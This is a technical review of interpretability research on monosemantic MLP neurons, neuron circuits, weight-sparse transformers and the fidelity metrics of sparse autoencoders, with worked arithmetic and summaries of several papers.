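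Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two connected things, and the auditors could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in the blind test by Bricken and colleagues scored zero.

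The earlier studies used older models and weaker tools, so the new figures don't show that those studies were wrong about the neurons they examined. Cammarata warns against treating his numbers as precise, because they depend on how the auditor defines one job and how many weak activations the auditor counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only earlier text.

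### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed in November 2026 with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many smaller ones called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of what matters for ordinary text seems to pass through the strong activations.

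They then traced which earlier neurons had caused each strong activation and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, each a distinct role of the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

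AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. A judge model could use a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because even a description as broad as "places in the western United States" would usually distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones. As with labels for latents, hard negatives (similar passages that don't activate the neuron) would be more informative.

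A stricter test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a language model had predicted, token by token, from the description. The replacements undid 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible replacements could. For example, if ablation increased the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacements could undo 0.008 of that, the predicted values would undo about 0.006. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the rest of the model uses from the neuron, at least when it is strongly active.

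Language models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies one strong cause of a neuron's activity, but it doesn't rule out others.

### What neurons add to the stream

Shone and Dunlap tried to answer three objections to using neurons: a neuron is often active on unrelated inputs, representations may change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They examined what neurons add to the residual stream, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

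Researchers have read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect later computation and averages the results over many tokens. This produces one matrix per layer, which researchers can use to find the words that a neuron's output makes the model more ready to produce.

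Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This matters for superposition because w is fixed, so a neuron whose w combined two unrelated concepts would add some of each whenever it was active. However, a neuron whose two poles had unrelated meanings would pass this test, since only one pole can be active at a time.

The result also depends on what the J-lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts that a model is ready to put into words as a small part of its processing, so the lens might miss a second concept outside that part. The lens is also somewhat noisy. In October, Anthropic reported that some tokens contribute very unreliable estimates to the average and described a version that filters them out.

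Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model. Facts were spread across neurons, and researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled the fact.

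*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion piece by the same researchers, tests neurons on practical tasks. The researchers chose neurons using the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training anything or collecting labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore have much the same weakness as dictionaries when someone can collect examples of a known property, but they take far fewer resources to set up.

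Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Each neuron has a direct counterpart in the fine-tuned model, whereas a dictionary trained on the original model might represent the fine-tuned one badly. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to study unlearning methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead.

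### Circuits made of neurons

The case for latents also relied on their smaller circuits, because Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents to explain subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output of the MLP layer, where the contributions of all its neurons have already been summed. The individual entries of that output have no special meaning, whereas the model applies SiLU and the multiplication to each hidden neuron separately.

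Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the MLP output, though still somewhat larger than those built from latents. The researchers closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect:

estimated effect = (value on the original prompt − value on the altered prompt) × gradient in a simplified model

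The simplified model holds the attention patterns, the rescaling of activations and part of the SiLU calculation fixed at their values for the prompt. This method, called RelP, needs one backward pass, while the older method used ten and can give noisy estimates in deep models. The researchers chose neurons with the simplified model but tested them in the original. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all the behaviour.

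This undermines the claim that circuits must use latents to be small, at least on short sentences with a fixed pattern. But the circuits still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 links to reach just over 80% faithfulness.

They also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with attribution graphs. They found 257 neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed groups similar to those of the latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other state capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron for naming capitals made the model answer with the state instead.

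Finding the same steps in a different model, with different units, makes the original account more credible. But the team chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups they hoped to find. Steering one of the groups, for the word "state", didn't change the model's top answer.

### What counts as one job

The 90% figure is the share of poles with one main job, and the share of neurons with one meaning could be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. The John neuron is also hard to classify, because its output has one meaning if we count the word "John" but two if we count what the word refers to. An auditor looking for passages about hacking would probably prefer a unit that separated the two.

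Offshoots raise a similar problem, because people can usually connect two things if they try. In one of the essay's illustrations, as 高 reports it, a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in fields, and eventually to broccoli. If that counts as coherent, it is hard to say what would be an arbitrary mixture. Watching offshoots appear one at a time during training is better evidence than explaining them afterwards, and Cammarata says he has watched this happen in some neurons.

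Language models make this worse when they serve as judges, because they are good at writing plausible explanations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a brain-scanning study that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish because the researchers deliberately left out a statistical correction. They report that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline when they studied modes. The 90% estimate needs a similar baseline to show how often the same auditors would find one main job for a direction that has none.

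In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look at similar neurons but treat polysemantic ones as widespread. Their system uses several AI agents to divide a neuron's activations into distinct meanings, and the resulting explanations predict the neuron's activity better than explanations written in one pass. Tigges and colleagues divide neurons into modes in a fairly similar way, and the two groups disagree mainly about how many neurons need dividing.

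The 7.8% figure also looks less impressive in other settings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original figure for Qwen3.6 also left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

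inneratom-ai also found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens. A neuron that receives mostly legal text, for instance, may look like a neuron for law. This may matter less in Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends less on the token, but nobody has yet checked.

Most of these tests use ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A safety team would especially want to know whether weak activations become important on these inputs, since the average loss on ordinary text could hide serious damage on rare inputs.

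*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports the reactions of several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda calls the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neurons could still be readable if he is right, because someone who can describe every neuron may still not know how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

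### What expansion would still buy

The residual stream has no neurons, so readable MLP neurons would not make it readable. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons from superposition. Correcting the classic examples therefore weakens the evidence for superposition but does not show how the residual stream stores information.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 450,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 entries. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. A method from Goodfire that divides a model's weights into working parts also found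 fewer such parts in MLP layers than there were neurons.

A dictionary could therefore still help separate what the residual stream carries. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly predicts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a model. He considers the MLP layers already fairly sparse, but thinks the residual stream needs a tool that finds small groups of related directions, and attention needs another that works on the weights.

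Defenders of dictionaries can also point to distinctions that no single neuron makes. Cammarata found that when a network has less room, one neuron may cover many kinds of car. If the network still distinguishes a taxi from a racing car, it must use a combination of neurons, and a dictionary can give that combination its own latent. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. He also reports, according to 高, that latents respond several times more broadly than neurons, whereas a finer vocabulary should respond more narrowly. A blind comparison of latents and hidden neurons in the same modern model, like the one by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, would help settle this.

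The other likely benefit of a sparse autoencoder is a shorter list of active units to interpret. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, though it covered only one place in the model and reconstructed the activations less accurately than the 2.9% limit might allow. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a system that automatically groups the neurons and describes each group.

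## The case for training the language model itself to be sparse

Researchers apply dictionaries, probes and neuron descriptions to language models that are already trained. A developer could instead train the model to be readable by limiting how many neurons or connections it can use. The model would be somewhat less efficient, but researchers could directly read the network that produces the answers, without the error that a reconstruction introduces.

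### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, described an early attempt at Anthropic. They changed the function that turns a neuron's total into its activation. The usual functions treat each neuron separately, while theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for the layer's neurons. Softmax converts these totals into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for larger totals. Each neuron's activation is its total multiplied by its share. If one neuron has a total of 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps nearly all of its 4. If all four have a total of 1, each keeps only a quarter. A feature on a single neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several comes out much weaker, so training favors giving features their own neurons.

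This change alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team fixed this by adding layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. The models then matched ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion weights. In a blind test, graders spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

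Adding normalization probably let superposition back in. Normalization gives the same result if every activation is ten times smaller, so a feature spread faintly over many neurons can regain its strength when no single neuron dominates. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalization than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the result fits the recovery in performance once the model could spread features this way. The graders had looked only at strong activations, so they would have missed these features. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about measuring readability this way.

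### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero, which removes most of the connections between neurons. Each neuron reads from only a few entries of the residual stream, whereas a neuron in an ordinary model reads from all of them. Spreading a concept over many entries would use up scarce connections, so training should favour storing it in one place.

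Training starts with all the weights in use. After each update, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number of weights it keeps falls over the first half of training, and the sparsest models end up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of activations at each point, which is a milder limit.

To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. Each node gets a switch, and a second round of training adjusts the switches while the model's weights stay fixed:

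pruning loss = task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

The researchers chose k, which sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is off stays at its average activation over ordinary training text. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right token.

They then pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model made it much worse at the task. Some of the size difference comes from measuring size in edges, because nearly every possible connection in a dense model has a nonzero weight. The circuits themselves are therefore more convincing evidence for sparse training than the ratio is.

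### A circuit for closing quotes

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to close with one, and the same goes for double quotes. The sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, ignoring the text in between.
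3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where a positive value makes the model predict a double quote and a negative value a single one.

The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 it uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without first choosing the task.

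Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is better evidence for this explanation than the circuit's small size, because the prediction could easily have been wrong and it concerned the model before pruning.

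Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Pruning is a kind of training, so it might assemble a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on sparse models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as OpenAI had found. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The circuit for the sensible version of the task,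 predicting "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

Some nodes also changed roles. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could solve them by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. This method always fails when both people have the same gender. Pruning often produced a circuit that failed in this way, although the original model gave the right answer 81% of the time.

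Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. The results count against the pruning method but don't show that sparse training fails to make models more readable. They do mean that a small circuit needs a further test on the full model, such as the test with long lists.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this undid most of the damage. The rules held up reliably for 15% of nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6%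 in another sparse model, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no simple explanation by this test.

### Two ways of paying

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights prevent. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. The researchers expect better methods to narrow the gap, but they think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published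 in November, describes both problems as current.

Researchers run a dictionary only when they want to inspect something, so it doesn't slow the deployed model, but it describes the model only approximately. With a sparse model, they can study the exact weights that produce an answer, although a pruned circuit still leaves out most of the model. A sparse model also takes more compute, both to train and to process each token. At the ratio Gao and colleagues give, training one to match a dense model that cost $1 million would cost $100 million to $1 billion, and a sparse model trained for $1 million would be much weaker.

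Leading AI companies seem unlikely to accept this penalty. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues already thought it would be a "tough sell" to ask companies to spend millions of dollars more for equal performance, and they had a far smaller penalty in mind. Gao and colleagues agree that training frontier models with their method is infeasible. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train readable ones.

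### Starting from a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried the first route by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training penalizes errors in these conversions. It also pushes the predictions of hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, towards those of the dense model.

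The researchers then edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and used a bridge to apply the same change to a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to make the dense model predict a colon after "return True" had a weaker effect. These are only two edits to hand-picked nodes. As Gao and colleagues point out, each bridge is also in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it brings back the reconstruction error that sparse training was meant to avoid.

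Other researchers have worked with larger models by making only part of the network sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) retrained existing models to use fewer attention links between tokens, increasing the pressure toward sparsity only while the prediction loss stayed near a target. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to 100 times fewer connections between components. A developer could plausibly deploy such a model because it performs almost as well as the original. But its weights are still dense, so its MLP layers are no easier to read.

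Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite a trained model's weights without training a separate replacement network. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can switch it off separately. The method needed less than 1% as much data as transcoders and other trained replacements to reach the same fidelity. It worked on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but only for one matrix at a time. Like transcoders, it gives researchers only an approximation of the original model. Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where the errors added up and they had to fine-tune the result.

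### Small models as objects of study

A sparse model can be useful without being deployed, which is the main answer to the objection that sparse models take too much computation. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of them, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in dense models. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of model behave alike, since both have difficulty predicting the same tokens and both made errors on the long lists, but this is far from showing that they share circuits. With current methods, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take at least 100 times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, which is hundreds of times what the Gemma Scope dictionaries took.

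Much smaller models can already help researchers test their tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active on a token. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model could distinguish passages that activate them from passages that don't 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss. The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer. But Korznikov et al. estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires making a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

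Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons the model used, so they could check whether other methods recovered them. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one MLP layer, giving each the correct width and number of active units. The neurons' output directions had an average similarity of 0.47 to the closest autoencoder latents and 0.71 to the closest transcoder latents, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder's higher score supports Paulo and colleagues' advice to use transcoders for MLP layers. The autoencoder did poorly even though the layer's output really was a sum of a few directions.

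## How much of the model's computation the decomposition loses

Korznikov and colleagues could check their autoencoder against the neurons it was meant to recover. For an ordinary language model, researchers instead check how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, and how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces that activation. They commonly use four measures, and an autoencoder can score almost perfectly on one and poorly on another.

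### Variance explained

The simplest measure compares only the activations and their reconstructions:

variance explained = 1 − (total of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total of ‖x − μ‖²)

Both totals cover a large sample of tokens, and μ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always returned the average would score 0. The figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is a score on this scale.

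A high score can be easy to get if activations vary much more along one direction than along the others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the error along such a direction from the error in everything else:

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the dominant direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share in the rest)

Here w is the share of the total variance that lies along the dominant direction. Suppose w is 0.9, and a dictionary reproduces that direction perfectly but misses 40% of the variance in all the other directions combined. The unexplained share of the total is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the dictionary still explains 96% of the variance.

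Two dictionaries with the same score can also lose different information. Suppose the model stores a text's language in one entry of the activation and its tone in another. One dictionary gets the language entry wrong by 0.5, and another gets the tone entry wrong by 0.5. Both have a squared error of 0.25, but only the first is useful for studying tone. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such pairs exist even when the error and the sparsity are exactly equal.

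Which dictionary loses less can depend on where researchers measure the error. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied the last step of a model, which converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal errors in the two directions before the step will differ by a factor of 10,000 in squared error after it. Using three language models, they trained dictionaries on the same information with and without this scaling. The dictionaries trained without it reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 settings, while those trained with it reconstructed the output scores better in 17 of the 18.

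### Prediction loss

A more direct test is to put the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse its predictions get. The prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.7 and 5% gives about 3. Researchers average the loss over a lot of text, replace x with x̂, and average it again. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the rise in loss as its main measure of fidelity and variance explained as a secondary one, because variance explained doesn't reflect how the errors affect later layers.

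It is hard to judge how much damage a dictionary does from the rise in loss alone, because that depends on how good the original model was. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes its reconstructions as high quality, with losses between 3.3 and 3.6 depending on the layer, compared with 3.3 for the original model. A rise of 0.3 means that the typical probability of the right token falls by about a quarter. In a series of forum posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq points out that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Lowering the loss by 0.5 takes little extra training for a weak model but an enormous amount for a strong one.

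Many papers convert the rise into a share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation set to zero − loss with x̂) / (loss with the activation set to zero − normal loss)

According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as without it, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a list of zeros, and a negative score means it is worse than zeros.

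Zeros are a very low standard for comparison, because setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a model deletes almost everything the model has computed about the text. In an example from the discussion of Bushnaq's post, the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the dictionary, and 13 with zeros. The score is 10/11, or 91%, although a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Readers also can't calculate the rise in loss from the score unless the paper gives the normal loss and the loss with zeros, and some papers don't.

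*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports results for a set of Pythia-70M dictionaries in which each latent could write to only 7 of the residual stream's 512 entries. This cut the number of learned values in the decoder by a factor of 73, yet the share of loss recovered stayed high. The result is hard to interpret because loss recovered is a lenient measure. Ordinary dictionaries may have far more learned values than they need, but the share would also stay high if the restriction did a good deal of damage.

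### Effective compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a stricter standard. Developers know roughly how prediction loss falls as training computation increases, so researchers can measure the loss with the reconstruction in place and estimate how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss. This amount is the model's effective compute.

OpenAI researchers applied both measures to a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 using its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, listed this tenfold reduction in equivalent compute among the method's limitations.

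Some arithmetic shows how both figures can be true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest is the reducible loss.

Suppose the reducible loss is 1 and is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Cutting compute to a tenth then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which raises the loss by 0.12. If setting the activation to zero would raise the loss by 6.7, a dictionary that raises it by 0.12 recovers 98.2% of the loss, because 0.12 is 1.8% of 6.7. These values are illustrative, but they show that the effect of a tenfold cut in compute can easily fit into the last 2% of the scale.

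| Rise in reducible loss | Effective compute remaining, if the power is −0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 3.5% | 50% |
| 12% | 10% |
| 26% | 1% |

Converting a rise in loss into an equivalent reduction in training compute depends heavily on the exponent that relates the two. With an exponent of −0.05, a 12% rise in loss is equivalent to training with about 10% of the original compute. With an exponent of −0.1, the figure is about 32%. To estimate the exponent, researchers need the losses of smaller models from the same family, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

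Effective compute also doesn't measure the share of the model's features that the dictionary has captured. Bushnaq notes that a dictionary might capture only half or a tenth of the features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. According to a comment in the same discussion, 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. If so, 10% of the compute could correspond to less than 10% of what the model has learned.

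### Dictionaries at many layers

Bushnaq thinks many people outside the field don't realize how much performance dictionaries lose. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's, which kept 10% of the effective compute. He guessed that most dictionaries keep 1% to 10%, or less, and said he would be surprised if any had reached 50% on a model that wasn't tiny.

These figures are for one dictionary at one layer. To trace a circuit, researchers need dictionaries at several layers, and Bushnaq argues that inserting them together could do further damage. If two dictionaries each raise the reducible loss by 12%, and the increases add up to 24%, the effective compute falls to about 1.4% at the power used above. A third such dictionary would lower it to about 0.2%.

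The rises in loss may not simply add up. Two dictionaries may lose the same information, so that the second does less harm than it would alone. The second may also do more harm, because the first distorts the activations it receives, making them differ from those it was trained on. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer, the resulting model agreed with the original on only half of the harder prompts, so they added the errors back in when they traced circuits.

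Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study, replied that he basically agreed. He called the comparison with zeros "really quite wonky" and said it gives misleadingly large numbers. But he added that there are two things to improve, reconstruction and researchers' ability to write explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for a latent to be active.

Neel Nanda also agreed that the problem is real and easy to overlook, but he doubted the remedy because the right scaling curve is usually hard to find. He normally reported the rise in loss without converting it to compute. He guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite a large drop in effective compute, and thought researchers should judge them by their performance on practical tasks. His team at DeepMind later did this, and the results for known concepts, described earlier, were mostly disappointing. Those results don't show that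 the compute measure is right, since a dictionary could lose 90% of the compute and keep everything that a particular task needs. But they do mean that researchers can no longer cite good performance on those tasks to excuse the low figure.

A comment in the same discussion suggests that anyone who trains a dictionary should spend some time talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse. An average loss can't show whether the model has become slightly worse at everything or has lost all knowledge of a few rare subjects, which would worry an auditor much more.

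### Losing less at the same sparsity

Researchers can always improve a reconstruction by letting more latents be active, so they compare training methods at the same L0. In 2024 they found several methods that outperformed the original L1 penalty.

The penalty shrinks even the latents that stay active. In the earlier example, the true amount was 1, λ was 0.2, and the best value for the latent was 0.9. Setting the latent to 1 would give no error and a penalty of 0.2. Setting it to 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19. The latent is active in both cases, so the shrinkage makes the reconstruction worse without making it sparser. Each active latent shrinks by the same 0.1, which is 5% of a latent whose true value is 2 but half of one whose true value is 0.2.

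*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* kept the same latents active and recalculated the best value for each. This improved the reconstructions but closed only part of the gap to a method without the penalty. The penalty also affects which directions the dictionary learns, and new values can't correct those directions.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its size:

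latent activation = (1 if the gate reading is above 0, otherwise 0) × ReLU(size reading)

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate readings, so it no longer pulls the sizes down. Because an on/off switch provides no gradient for training, the researchers also train the gate readings to produce a reasonable reconstruction by themselves. In models with up to 7 billion weights, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for comparable fidelity. Gated autoencoders take 50% more computation per training step, so the researchers gave the ordinary ones 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. Raters who mostly didn't know which kind of latent they were seeing found the two about equally interpretable.

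Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, achieved much the same separation with a simpler rule, called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, otherwise 0

JumpReLU sets the encoder's reading z for a latent to zero unless it exceeds θ, a threshold learned in training. Suppose the reading is 1 when a feature is present, and interference produces readings of up to 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU can remove the interference only if the encoder subtracts 0.3 from every reading, which also reduces the 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and leaves the 1 unchanged.

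The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, a count that normally provides no useful gradient for training. But the average count over many tokens falls smoothly as the threshold rises, because latents with values just above the threshold switch off. The researchers therefore estimate the gradient from values within a narrow window around the threshold.

In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three depths of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than the Gated design at any given sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK, a rival rule from OpenAI. But compared with Gated, both JumpReLU and TopK produce more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or about 80 at most.

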